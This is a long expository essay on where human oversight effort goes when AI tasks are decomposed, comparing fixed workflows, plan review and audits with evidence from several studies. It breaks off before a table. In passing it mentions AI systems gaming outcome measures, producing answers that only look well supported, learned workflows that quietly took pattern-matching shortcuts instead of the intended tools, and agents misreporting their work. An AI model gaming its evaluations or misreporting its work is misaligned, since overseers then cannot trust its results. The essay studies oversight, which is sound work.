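# Where human oversight effort goes: fixed workflows, plan review and post-hoc audits

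## Three places to spend oversight effort

Human oversight of AI is the work people do to direct, check and correct an AI system. Much of this work concerns tasks that are too long or too intricate for a language model to finish reliably in one step. These tasks have to be divided into smaller steps, and this division is called a decomposition. People can write the decomposition themselves before any work starts, approve or reject one that the model proposes, or let the model proceed and check the result. Each option takes human hours at a different stage, and those hours grow at different rates as tasks become more numerous or harder. Most of the direct evidence on how people spend these hours comes from software development, and some of it comes from companies describing their own products.

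### One question, many papers

Suppose a team has a large stack of papers, each on a randomized controlled trial (an experiment that assigns participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group), and wants to know whether each trial used a placebo. A placebo mimics the treatment without its active ingredient, so that participants cannot tell which group they are in. Knowing whether a trial had one helps a reader judge how far to trust the result. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes using a language model to answer this question at Ought, the machine learning lab behind Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature. The lab chose the task partly because it is fairly easy. Searching for the word "placebo" can still give the wrong answer, since one of the papers uses it in a sentence about the absence of a placebo condition.

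Reppert and colleagues wrote a decomposition with two routes to the answer. One route identifies the trial's arms (its groups of participants), describes each arm, checks whether any of them looks like a placebo, and then checks whether participants could tell which arm they were in. The other route checks each paragraph of the paper separately for signs of a placebo and pools the results. A last step combines the two routes.

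This lets a supervisor see where things go wrong. Elicit's earlier method picked the single most relevant paragraph and answered from it. It classified 71% of 48 test trials correctly. All 14 trials it got wrong had a placebo, and the selection step had missed the passage that stated this most clearly. So the search needed fixing more than the answering did. The new decomposition reached 98%.

The traces (a trace is the stored record of a system's steps, tool calls and intermediate results) also held a less flattering finding: nearly all of the gain came from the paragraph route. In a worked example about the antibiotic azithromycin, the route through the arms ended in "unclear", because the model answered that participants could tell the arms apart. It had just described the placebo as coming in an identical bottle. The final answer was "yes", which was right, and a person who saw only that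 answer would have learned nothing about the faulty step. (A crude keyword rule scored 94% on the same test, so the example is useful for showing where people can look, and less so for showing how much a decomposition gains.)

### Process and outcome

Ought (2022) had made the general case for this kind of supervision the previous April, in an essay that places machine learning systems on a spectrum. Process-based systems are at one end, and Ought describes them as resting on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps". Outcome-based systems are at the other end and rest on "end-to-end optimization, with supervision of final results", meaning that training adjusts all the parts together based only on how well the whole performs.

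The essay's example of trust in a process is the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no set of very similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them. The contrasting example is MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess and shogi at expert level. One of its components looks like a model of the world, but it need not represent anything a person would recognize, because training tuned all the components jointly for reward.

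Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising process rather than outcomes. For some tasks, such as forecasts over decades, nobody can wait for the outcome. Where outcomes are available, a capable system may score well on the measure in ways nobody wanted. The first reason has little force for the placebo question, because a person can check the answer by opening the paper, which is why auditing is an option there. The second has more force, even in this mild case, because a team that rewards answers that look well supported may get answers that only look that way.

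Building a process-based system means reducing a long task to short subtasks that make sense on their own. The essay says the designer can do this, "or for better scalability on-the-fly by the system itself", since dividing a task is just another subtask. The human effort required depends mostly on who divides the task. If the designer does it, people work on the structure once. If the system does it, the structure may still be readable, but no person has read it, and somebody has to decide whether to read it every time, some of the time or never. The essay does not estimate how many hours either approach takes.

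Ought's essay on the Alignment Forum predicts that if a system is divided into meaningful components and every component is trained to raise one overall score, the components will soon stop making sense in isolation. Ought hopes to counter this with a system that evaluates proposed changes to itself and rejects those that blur a component's role. A commenter on the essay doubted that anyone maintaining a real system would add such a rule while under pressure to improve the score, and suggested that modular systems might instead win on price, because many applications can share the cost of one component. The comment explains the incentives more convincingly than the essay does, and its point about shared costs is also the basic economic argument for fixed workflows.

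OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* later used the phrase more narrowly, to mean feedback on individual steps of a maths solution as a training signal. A January 2025 update to *Thoughts on process-based supervision* also calls the idea MONA, for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". This section is about people who supervise a system's work, whatever signal trained the system.

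### Who writes the structure, and when a person looks

Reppert and colleagues sort cases of process supervision by who designs the steps (a developer, an end user, the model or a mixture), who supervises them, and for what purpose. The purpose may be to repair the decomposition, correct errors during a run, decide whether to trust a final answer, or produce a training signal. This section distinguishes three arrangements using only who designs the steps and when a person looks at them.

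A fixed workflow is a decomposition that people write in advance and reuse for every task of the same type. A task type is a group of tasks that one workflow can serve. For the stack of papers, the team writes out the two routes, tests them on papers whose answers it already knows, fixes what fails and then runs the whole stack. People examine the structure closely before the real work begins, and after that they see only the papers that the workflow does not handle.

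In plan review, the model proposes how to break each task into steps, and a person reads the plan and edits, approves or rejects it before the model carries it out. For one paper, the plan might be to find the methods section, list the groups, and look for any statement about who knew which treatment they were getting. With a stack of papers this uniform, the plans would be nearly identical, and a sensible reviewer would soon approve one and apply it to every paper. The team would then have a fixed workflow drafted by a model. Plan review suits tasks that differ from one another, so the placebo example is somewhat unfair to it.

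In a post-hoc audit, a person checks the finished result, or the trace of how the system produced it, for every paper or for a sample. The check needs evidence beyond the model's own account. Zhu and Cai (2026) argue in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that verification must compare the observed state of the world with the objective, rather than ask the same model whether it believes it succeeded. To check an answer about a placebo, the person has to open the paper.

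People at work mix these. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they oversee software agents, meaning systems that plan and act on their own by using tools. They found four kinds of oversight:

- a priori control, such as standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions
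- co-planning, in which developer and agent draft a plan and break up the task together
- real-time monitoring
- post hoc review of the output, which participants discussed most

Co-planning and post hoc review correspond closely to plan review and auditing. A priori control is looser than a fixed workflow, since a list of forbidden actions limits an agent without telling it how to divide the job. Real-time monitoring matches none of the three arrangements, and there is some reason to leave it out, since the interview participants rarely did it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because the developers had already cut their tasks into small pieces, so the finding may not apply to long runs. The sample was also small, and 12 of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

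Permission prompts are also different from plan review. A person answering a permission prompt decides whether to approve one action by an agent, such as deleting a file. They can answer dozens of these prompts without ever seeing the plan the actions belong to.

### When nobody wrote the structure

All of this assumes that someone can write or read the task's decomposition beforehand. Some recent systems learn how to decompose tasks in training. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models that coordinate other models, distinguishes predefined workflows, where the set of subagents (helper agents that each take a subtask) is fixed before execution, from "agent swarms", where an orchestrator creates subagents during the run with whatever roles and tools the task seems to need.

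The best-documented commercial case is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, describes a swarm of up to 100 subagents that the model creates and directs "without any predefined subagents or workflow". For the successor K2.6, released in April, the company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports 300 subagents at once and more than 4,000 tool calls in a single task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* compares the swarm to a company with bosses and employees, except that it "isn't designed by humans".

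These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but the 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* also classes the orchestrator as a learned policy, with creating a subagent as one of its actions. Kimi is the only industrial system in that survey whose maker openly reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, so it is hard to know how common the practice is.

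A learned task structure is a way of dividing tasks that a model acquired in training and that nobody wrote or approved. A supervisor has nothing to approve in advance. In the research system of *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), the main agent decides at each step, from the evidence gathered so far, whether to do the search itself or hand a question to subagents. A plan requested at the start of such a run would be a forecast, and the run might depart from it for good reasons. People can still cap the budget or withhold tools, which limits what the system may do but not how it divides the task.

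Human overseers can check the structure itself only through audits, and the records can be hard to work with. In *From Delegation to Coordination*, each subagent searches in its own isolated context, and the main agent receives only reports that have passed an automated check. If a subagent misread a trial's methods section, an auditor who follows the main agent's record will find a tidy report with citations, and will have to read the subagent's own record to see the mistake. Ought's point about MuZero may also apply. If training rewarded only the final answer, a subagent labelled "placebo checker" may not do what its label suggests, though this is an inference from the essay and nobody has measured it in these systems.

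### What counts as effort

Oversight effort here means the hours people spend designing, reviewing, auditing and correcting. Design includes preparing to evaluate a workflow as well as writing down its steps. Reppert and colleagues needed reference answers to evaluate their placebo workflow. For each case, two hired workers separately wrote an answer, and a trusted member of the lab then settled the final version, more often than not after substantial changes. All of that time counts toward the oversight effort for the workflow.

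The workflow then needs maintenance. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called his agent's file of base instructions the most important asset, one "you're constantly maintaining, improving, and iterating". Handling exceptions also takes time, and how many reach a person depends on what the system flags. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a design in which a component that encounters uncertainty sends a request to the orchestrator, which decides whether to pass it on to a human. If the workflow mishandles a paper without triggering a request, the error goes into the results without being flagged.

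People spend oversight effort on reading plans, auditing results and correcting the agent's work. Correction is the easiest to overlook, but it can lead to a second full review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that after asking an agent for a fix, they felt they had to review the whole output again in case the agent had changed something else.

Human oversight effort does not include computing use. The placebo workflow calls a model on every paragraph of every paper, which takes a lot of processing but no extra human attention. Computing use can rise while human effort falls, or the reverse. Product reports tend to give more detail about speed than about computing use. *Kimi K2.5 Creates Its Own Workforce* notes that subagents made the model 3 to 4.5 times faster and that Moonshot did not disclose how much processing and memory they used. The developers in the Microsoft interviews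 had generous usage limits and gave little thought to computing use, which would not be true everywhere.

The other is the harm from errors that nobody catches. An audit takes the same ten minutes whether the auditor spots the mistake or reads past it, so we can't rank the arrangements by hours alone. We also need the detection rate (the share of real errors that a reviewer or an automated check catches) and some estimate of the harm a missed error does. For example, wrongly recording that a trial used a placebo makes weak evidence look strong.

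For the hours, the running example uses the following notation. The values are invented, chosen to be easy to work with.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | papers in the stack | varies |
| *D* | time to design one workflow | 40 hours |
| *e* | share of papers that become exceptions | 2% |
| *x* | time to resolve one exception | 15 minutes |
| *p* | time to review one plan | 3 minutes |
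| *a* | time to audit one result | 10 minutes |
| *n* | results audited | depends on the errors the team wants to find |

The break-even volume, the number of papers above which designing a workflow takes less effort than reviewing every plan, depends on *D*, *e*, *x* and *p*. Three minutes is a plausible time to review a short plan about one paper, but far too little for a plan to rebuild a payment system. An audit takes longer than a plan review in this example because the auditor has to find the relevant passage in the paper. The example counts no time for maintenance or correction, so it understates the work a fixed workflow needs if the kind of papers changes over time, and the work auditing needs if many of the audited answers have to be corrected.

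## The case for designing a workflow once

People who favor fixed workflows will spend forty hours designing one for a question that a person can check in ten minutes by opening the paper, because they expect to do the design only once. The workflow then applies the expert's judgment to every later paper without taking more of the expert's time.

*Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) takes this idea furthest by proposing a shared store of workflows that software agents build and test, and that expert developers can review and approve before release. Many users then run the same workflow. If an expert spends three hours checking a workflow for recommending hotels and ten thousand people use it, the check works out to about one second of expert time per user.

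A written workflow also gives each step a known purpose, so a designer can test the step alone. For example, the placebo workflow has a step that lists a trial's arms, and a designer can give it a paper with three arms and check that it lists three. This works best when the step receives only its own input. *Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) builds workflows from "pseudo-tools", calls to a language model that receive only the material for one subtask. A pseudo-tool that passes its test should behave much the same inside the workflow, because the rest of the run can affect it only through its input.

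Failures also tend to recur, so one repair can prevent many. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) cites MAST, which groups the failures found in thousands of traces from multi-agent systems into fourteen types. A type is broader than a single faulty step, so fourteen types may need far more than fourteen repairs. But the list would be much longer if each failure had its own cause.

### From a doctor's routine to a working script

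*Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that automate a task a breast specialist in Brazil had been doing by hand. For each patient, she logged in to a laboratory's web portal, found the mammography and ultrasound reports, and downloaded them. One of the systems was a script in which programmers specified every action on the page. This is a purely fixed workflow because no language model takes part in running it.

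The designers first had to find out what the doctor did, including the things she probably did without thinking. Besides reports, the portal holds letters that help surgeons locate a lesion before an operation, and the letters have similar titles to the reports. The doctor knew to skip the letters, but the script needed a rule, and the titles were too inconsistent for a rule based on them alone. The team discovered that they could pin a bar that displayed a report's text, so the script could identify documents by their content. This part of the procedure came from studying the website, and interviewing the doctor would not have revealed it.

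The team then wrote the procedure as nine steps, from reading the list of patients to marking each one as done. In tests, the script sometimes saved the wrong document. The team ruled out the size of the browser window and found the cause in the logs. The script picked the largest frame on the page, which did not always contain the report and was sometimes still loading. They corrected the rule, and the failure did not come back in later tests. Replacing the wrong documents by hand would have fixed only those documents.

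### Repairing a workflow by reading its traces

The work is harder when the steps are calls to a language model, because a step can fail without breaking any rule a programmer wrote. Reppert and colleagues developed iterated decomposition to handle this. A designer starts with the smallest breakdown of the task that might work and runs it on cases with known answers, then scores the results and reads the traces to find which step failed. The designer improves that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or rewording its instructions, and repeats the cycle until the results are good enough or the time or money runs out. To make reading the traces practical, the team built a viewer called ICE, which records the inputs and outputs of every step, even in runs with thousands of model calls, and lets a designer compare all the calls to one step side by side.

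Their work on adherence shows how traces can help identify which step is causing errors. The task was to report how well participants in each arm of a trial had stuck to the treatment, and Elicit's existing method got 53% of the answers right. In 80% of the errors, the system answered that the paper did not mention adherence when it did. There were 51 such errors, and in every one the search step had chosen a paragraph without the answer. When the team supplied the right passages by hand, accuracy rose to 77%. Better search would therefore help, but even a perfect search would leave almost a quarter of the answers wrong unless the answering step improved too.

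A better search method brought accuracy to 61%, and showing the answering step some worked examples from experts brought it to 70%. Adding a step to discard irrelevant paragraphs or one to fill in missing context seemed just as sensible, but either one lowered accuracy to 54%. Designers therefore need the known cases to check whether a sensible change helps.

The team applied the method to several tasks beyond the yes-or-no placebo question:

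| Task | Test cases | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Name the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Name the arms of each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Report adherence in each arm | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The last row matters most for the claim that design effort carries over. The designers developed the method on medical trials, and it gave a similar gain on papers from another field. The samples are small, though, and the 135 adherence answers are not independent because they come from a smaller number of trials. The models date from 2022. Even after the repairs, roughly three in ten answers were wrong on most of these tasks, so a team using the workflows would still have had a lot of auditing to do.

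### What teams run in practice

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether organizations build this way. Between April and November 2025, the researchers interviewed 20 teams, 14 with systems in full production and 6 with pilots, and surveyed 306 practitioners. They based their main findings on the 86 survey responses that described a system in production or in a pilot. Respondents could skip questions, so most of the percentages are based on fewer than 86 answers.

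Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which people set the sequence of tasks in advance. One system prepares requests for insurance approval for clinicians. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model works out how to do each of these tasks but cannot change their order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so in an isolated environment with strict automated checks. The teams said they chose workflows because they could control them and keep experts involved.

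In the survey, 68% of the 60 respondents who answered the question said their system ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene (the abstract says "at most 10"), and 47% said fewer than five. These numbers fit the case for fixed workflows, since a run of five steps leaves a model little to plan. But they also mean that people step in often, and a workflow that stops for a person every five steps may take more human time than one long run with an audit at the end. Checking outputs takes human time too, and 74% of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods relied on people to do it. The popularity of structured workflows is therefore good evidence that teams find them reliable enough to use, but much weaker evidence that they save time.

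The sample also favors successful systems. Pan and colleagues began with teams in their own professional network and studied only systems that had reached users, so the sample excludes any workflow that a team designed and then abandoned. They present the results as qualitative evidence about how practitioners work and warn against reading them as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Fixed workflows against agents that plan as they go

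Kumar and colleagues tested the preference directly. They built fixed workflows by hand for 19 tasks and compared each one with an agent that had the same tools but no written sequence. The agent worked in a loop, choosing a tool, looking at the result and deciding what to do next. They also tried a single call to the model without tools. Some of the results, with costs in dollars per 100 cases:

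| Task | Fixed workflow | Planning agent | Single call | Workflow cost | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions | 75% | 32% | 62% | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| Tax rules | 50% | 15% | 11% | 1.01 | 3.49 |
| Patient records | 87% | 69% | 0% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Murder mysteries | 68% | 62% | 52% | 0.47 | 1.34 |
| Trip planning | 21% | 16% | 17% | 0.37 | 1.19 |
| Retail customer service | 52% | 56% | 11% | 4.75 | 7.03 |
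| Working out dates | 84% | 93% | 52% | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 63% | 72% | 93% | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 64% | 56% | 47% | 0.70 | 1.66 |

The fixed workflow was more accurate on 12 tasks and the agent on 7. The workflow was cheaper on all 19, and its average cost was less than half the agent's. The cost result is more robust than the accuracy result, because about half of the average accuracy advantage comes from two tasks, the financial questions and the tax rules. The researchers also tuned the workflows on practice cases, while the agent ran on a default prompt. The comparison therefore shows how much a written sequence adds to a given set of tools, and a carefully tuned agent might do better. All runs used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and a stronger planner might close some of the gap.

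Schulz and colleagues found the same pattern at the clinic. Their second system was an agent that received instructions in plain language and operated the portal itself. Over two rounds a week apart, the script collected all 142 target reports and 5 wrong documents. The agent missed 5 reports and collected 11 wrong documents. It took 207 seconds per patient and cost about 19 cents per report, compared with 16 seconds and 3 cents for the script. Two conditions favored the script, since the agent used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, and the portal's layout did not change during the study.

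A model can also do the designing. Parmar (2026), in *Separating Intelligence from Execution*, describes an engine in which an agent explores the available tools once and writes a workflow as a structured file. After that, a single command runs the file without any model. The test task was to copy the inventory of a large computer cluster into a database, and the workflow had 67 steps. Over *K* runs, the two approaches cost, in tokens (the units of text that a model processes):

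- workflow: 54,000 + 150 × *K*
- agent that plans every run: about 1,247,000 × *K*

On these figures, the first run alone saves more tokens than designing the workflow used. However, Parmar estimated the token counts from assumed amounts per step and never measured an agent doing the job. The estimate also assumes that the agent makes some 2,000 calls one at a time, when a capable agent would more likely write a loop. The paper's appendix gives a different total for the agent, about 1,315,000. The formula is more useful than the numbers because it can also be used to calculate the break-even volume in human hours.

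These are all computing costs, and a workflow that halves them could still have taken its designers more time than supervising the agent would have.

Reppert and colleagues expected language models to eventually take over the designer's work, including the analysis of errors. Kumar and colleagues have built something close to that. In one of their methods, a strong model reads the workflow's code and the traces of failed cases, then proposes an edit, which the system keeps if accuracy improves. On eight tasks, workflows written by people averaged 55%, while the model's workflows, which used the same hand-built tools, averaged 69%. The second figure is probably somewhat too high, because the best version was chosen and scored on the same cases.

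This could considerably reduce design time, but it weakens one of the arguments for spending that time. On three tasks, the learning methods produced plain code, sometimes hundreds of steps long, that did not use the intended tools and solved the problem by searching for patterns. Most of these shortcuts worked on new cases, but nobody had chosen this approach, and a person would have to read the code to discover it. Kumar and colleagues leave auditing such workflows to future research.

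### Exceptions, changes and shared mistakes

*ProAgent* (2023) states the traditional complaint that hand-written automation takes heavy labor to build and then struggles with tasks that require decisions along the way. The exceptions left for people are usually the hard cases. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), which sets out how to count the human work left after automation, warns against treating an agent's success rate as the share of labor it has removed. In its example, exceptions become 50% more laborious once agents handle the ordinary cases, and they alone then take 60% of the hours the whole process used before, which implies that they originally took 40%. People who see only exceptions may also get worse at handling them, because automation can deprive operators of the routine practice they need for rare and difficult cases, as *Reality Is the Final Verifier* notes.

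Defenders reply that a fixed sequence can still be flexible inside each step, as in the insurance system. A workflow can also have branches. In the retail customer service task, Kumar and colleagues used a model call to choose which of several workflow variants should handle a request. I think branches work well for variation that the designers foresaw, but each one adds design work, and a task type with enough branches starts to look like several task types.

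Conditions also change when a website moves a button or the stack of papers starts to include a kind of trial that the designers never saw. Pan and colleagues found that a newer model can also break a workflow, because the prompts and checks become closely fitted to one model's behavior. One team kept old models running alongside new ones for this reason. The clinic study doesn't measure how much upkeep a script needs, because the portal stayed the same. *Are LLM Agents the New RPA?* (Průcha, Matoušková and Strnad, 2025) compared scripts with an agent that operates a computer through its screen, on data entry, monitoring and document extraction. The scripts were faster and more reliable in stable, repetitive settings, and the agent was more flexible when interfaces changed.

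The standard advice to rerun known cases after every change and repair whatever fails is sound, but it only works for teams that have such cases. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed worked without a benchmark set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons of versions and similar signals. Unlike a script that can't find a button, which usually stops and gets noticed, a language model step that has become slightly worse keeps producing answers. A team without test cases may not find out for a long time.

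A design error does the most damage when it produces no exceptions. Suppose the placebo workflow doesn't recognize sham surgery, in which surgeons make an incision but leave out the treatment. It would record every trial that used sham surgery as having no placebo. Random mistakes partly cancel out across many trials, but these would all be in the same direction and distort any summary of the surgical trials. Testing on the known cases might not reveal the error either, since designers who forgot sham surgery when writing the steps could easily forget it when choosing the tests.

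Consistency makes an error easier to repair once somebody has found it. The team can correct one step and rerun the whole stack, much as the clinic's programmers corrected one rule about frames. The clinic's agent was harder to repair because it missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, with the same patients and instructions, and Schulz and colleagues could not say why. This advantage depends on somebody looking at finished results, including those that nothing has flagged, so a fixed workflow needs at least a small audit alongside it.

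Some experts can recognize a good answer but can't write down their procedure for reaching it. Reppert and colleagues partly solved this by asking experts for worked examples instead of rules. An expert marks the relevant paragraph and writes the answer, and the model gets several of these examples as a pattern to follow. The gain was larger on tasks that depended on unstated background knowledge. In the adherence task, the answering step had previously reported only that compliance was good, but with examples it included the figures a paper gave. However, while a designer can read a rule and see what it covers, they can't tell from a set of examples which features the model has picked up.

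A written procedure can also be worse than none. On the penguin questions, the single call scored 93% and the hand-built workflow 63%, and the single call also beat both alternatives on two other tasks. When the model already handles a task well, dividing it into steps may only add places for errors. A team can check this with little effort by trying the single call before designing a workflow.

### The hours nobody has counted

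The case for designing a workflow once depends on comparing human hours, but there does not seem to be a published count of the hours designers spend on a workflow, from the first interview through maintenance. The available figures measure other things. Kumar and colleagues built their workflows over about six weeks, with each co-author taking one to three tasks while the group also reviewed literature and refined its shared software. Each workflow could therefore have taken anywhere from a few days to several weeks of work. Two of the teams in Pan and colleagues' interviews spent months collecting and labeling test data with experts, which suggests that preparing the known cases can be a large part of the work. Reppert and colleagues preferred methods that needed at most a few hours of expert labeling, but this was a limit they set for one component, not a record of the time the whole project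 took.

*ChatDev 2.0* (2026), which presents a platform for assembling workflows without code, estimates authoring effort in lines and characters of configuration. These are a poor measure of time, since even a short file can take a week to think through. Průcha and colleagues address the question more directly, finding that the agent was much quicker to develop than the scripts. This is the only comparison of building effort among these studies, and it favors the agent over fixed workflows. However, building is only part of design effort, and a script that takes longer to write may still take fewer hours overall if it runs for years on a stable system. The forty hours in the running example remain a guess, as does any break-even volume based on them.

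## The case for approving each plan before it runs

A team that faces a question only once has no reason to spend even four hours building a workflow for it. Plan review needs no such preparation, so work can begin a few minutes after the model writes a plan.

Plan review saves effort because a plan is usually much shorter than the work it leads to. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research system that shows its user a plan before it browses the web, writes code or handles files. On three of the paper's four sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps, and the longest had nine. Carrying out a plan can take an agent from a few minutes to several hours.

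A person reviewing the plan can also correct a misread goal before the agent acts. In one of Mozannar and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a Surface laptop charger, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that Microsoft sells the official charger only on its own site, they can change the shop in the plan. An audit would reveal the problem only after the order had gone through.

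A bad plan does more damage when more work depends on it. In *SPOQ*, Carbowitz and Kumar (2026) present a method for running several coding agents in parallel. They argue that a flawed plan may spoil several tasks that build on each other, whereas a team can rerun a single failed task with some feedback.

### What a reviewer does

Suppose somebody asks the team with the stack of papers whether a published review would reach the same conclusion without the trials that nobody registered in advance. (To register a trial, researchers publicly list its design and main outcome before it starts, which makes it harder to switch outcomes later.) An agent proposes four steps:

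1. list the trials in the review
2. look up each trial in a public registry
3. remove the trials that have no entry
4. recalculate the average effect

The reviewer compares the plan with what the person wanted. Step 3 would keep a trial that its researchers registered a year after it ended, so the plan answers a slightly different question. Correcting the step before the plan runs takes a few words. If nobody notices until the end, someone has to check every date and redo the calculation. The reviewer also looks for missing steps. This plan, for example, has no check for two papers that report the same trial.

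A checklist can make plan review more systematic. Carbowitz and Kumar score each plan on ten questions, such as whether the tasks cover every success criterion and whether the plan states which tasks depend on which. A plan passes if it averages at least 95 out of 100 and scores no lower than 90 on any question. In their experience, more than half of the plans that scored below 90 on any question needed rework later, compared with under 10% of those that averaged above 95.

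In Magentic-UI, the lead agent asks a question if the request is unclear, then writes the plan as a list in ordinary language. The user can edit the list, comment on it or ask for a new one, and nothing runs until they accept it. The designers chose lists over programs, which would allow more complicated plans but which most users would struggle to read. The lists are easy to review partly because they are simple, with no branches or parallel steps.

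The three minutes in the running example cover one plan, but a task may need several. If the registry turns out to have no dates for older trials, the agent needs a new plan, and someone has to review that too. Magentic-UI asks the user to approve the new plan whenever it replans. On a set of 53 browser puzzles, it replanned in 52.9% of tasks. Those tests ran without people, but with a reviewer present, each new plan would have needed another review.

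### Does early attention save attention later?

Mozannar and colleagues say that co-planning "front-loads the interaction cost". The user spends more attention at the start, hoping to spend less later and get a better result.

The test used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Answering them may require web searches, files and code. A second language model simulated the user by giving feedback on the plan, answering requests for help and supplying a final answer if the system failed to produce one.

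| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a request for help | Requests in each of those tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | 30.3% | none | none |
| Simulated user with a stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Simulated user with extra information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

The gains are large, but it is hard to tell how much came from reviewing plans. The system relied on the best-performing simulated user for the final answer in 18% of tasks. The extra information also included a human-written plan for solving each question, whereas someone reviewing a plan for a new task has no working solution to compare it with.

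The figures for requests also appear to count only the help that the system asked for while working, leaving out the feedback that the simulated user had already given on the plan. Mozannar and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. They have a fair point about timing, but real users will often know less than the simulated one did.

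The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour while it ran three tasks at once (ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes and comparing aquarium tickets). Seven participants edited plans before execution, usually to add their own preferences. This supports plan review, because a workflow written for everybody can't include each person's preferences. But five participants found the plans wordy or disliked steps that combined several ideas. Participants also wanted to change plans during the work, since nobody could foresee every decision. Three found it excessive to have to approve a new plan right after asking for the change.

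The study did not measure whether time spent on plans saved time later, and Mozannar and colleagues say finding out would take long controlled trials. Users can save a successful plan and run it again, which brings them closer to a fixed workflow.

### Plans for software projects

People who work with coding agents already make most of the decisions that belong in a plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

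These percentages don't measure plan approval, because they don't separate planning decisions that users put in their first request from plans that Claude proposed and users accepted. They also depend on a model's reading of the transcripts to attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. Still, they suggest that many users have views about the plan and that a review would let them express those views. A review would also show users the other 30% of planning decisions, which Claude made. Those may matter a good deal, because Claude took about 16 actions per prompt when it made most of the planning decisions, compared with an overall average of about 10.

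The value of a review probably depends on how much the reviewer knows about the task. Anthropic rated how much each user seemed to know about theirs. Sessions with novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or above. This is a correlation, and it concerns whole sessions rather than plans. Still, a person who doesn't know that a trial can be registered late will not notice the problem in step 3.

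Takerngsaksiri and colleagues (2024) described an early workplace example, HULA, after deploying it at the software company Atlassian. Engineers could refine the agent's coding plan and later review its code. *AppLooper* (He, Liang and Liang, 2026) reports that engineers thought HULA could reduce the effort of planning and coding on some straightforward tasks but had concerns about code quality. Perceived effort is weaker evidence than recorded hours. A high approval rate for plans would not be conclusive either, because a reviewer can approve a plan without noticing what is wrong with it.

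AppLooper's summary of research by Tang and colleagues gives some indirect support for early correction. In 91.49% of the visible misunderstandings between developers and coding agents that were eventually resolved, the user had to correct the agent explicitly. Tang and colleagues found these cases by looking for developers who pushed back, which tends to raise the figure. Some of the misunderstandings also concerned how agents carried out the work or reported on it, and reading a plan would not have prevented those.

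Carbowitz and Kumar ran their method on four software tasks, once autonomously and once with a person who reviewed and refined the plan, and compared the results.

| Average per task | Autonomous | Human-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Test pass rate | 96.5% | 99.75% |
| Defects | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Security issues in the final evaluation | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Rounds of rework | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Code churn, in lines | 5.75 | 104.25 |

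Carbowitz and Kumar tested their own method on only four tasks, so their results call for caution. In another of their experiments on the same tasks, the method used automated checks of the plan and the code, apparently without a human reviewer, and also reached a pass rate of 99.75%. The pass rates of two seemingly autonomous versions therefore differed by as much as those of the autonomous and human-assisted versions. The human-assisted version still had fewer defects, with 0.03 per task compared with 0.20 in the other experiment. The security figures are harder to use because Carbowitz and Kumar interpret a higher number as better detection in one experiment and a lower number as better code in the other.

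Rework increased with a human reviewer, although the argument for plan review implies that it should decrease. Carbowitz and Kumar argue that the autonomous version did little rework because it left defects in place. That may be right. The comparison gives some idea of the benefits of review, but it did not measure how much of the reviewer's time they required.

A person also reviewed plans from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a smaller model run on in-house hardware, and the share of requirements that the plans covered rose from 88.75% to 95%. The reviewer added edge cases, such as how the software should renew login credentials, and separated tasks that the model had treated as independent even though they affected each other. An experienced reader can find gaps like these before any code exists.

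### Editing plans that were already right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest controlled test of these ideas, with 248 people recruited online. Each person worked through six everyday tasks in a simulated environment with an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a weak model by current standards.

The researchers varied whether participants could edit the assistant's plan and, independently, whether they could supervise its execution. This produced four groups of about 60 people. Participants who could edit the plan could add, delete, reword or split steps. Those who could supervise execution could approve each action, give feedback or choose a different action. The model's original plan was correct for three of the six tasks and flawed for the other three.

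The researchers scored every plan from 1 to 5. In the table, the scores after editing cover both groups that could edit, and the last four columns show how often each group ended with a correct result.

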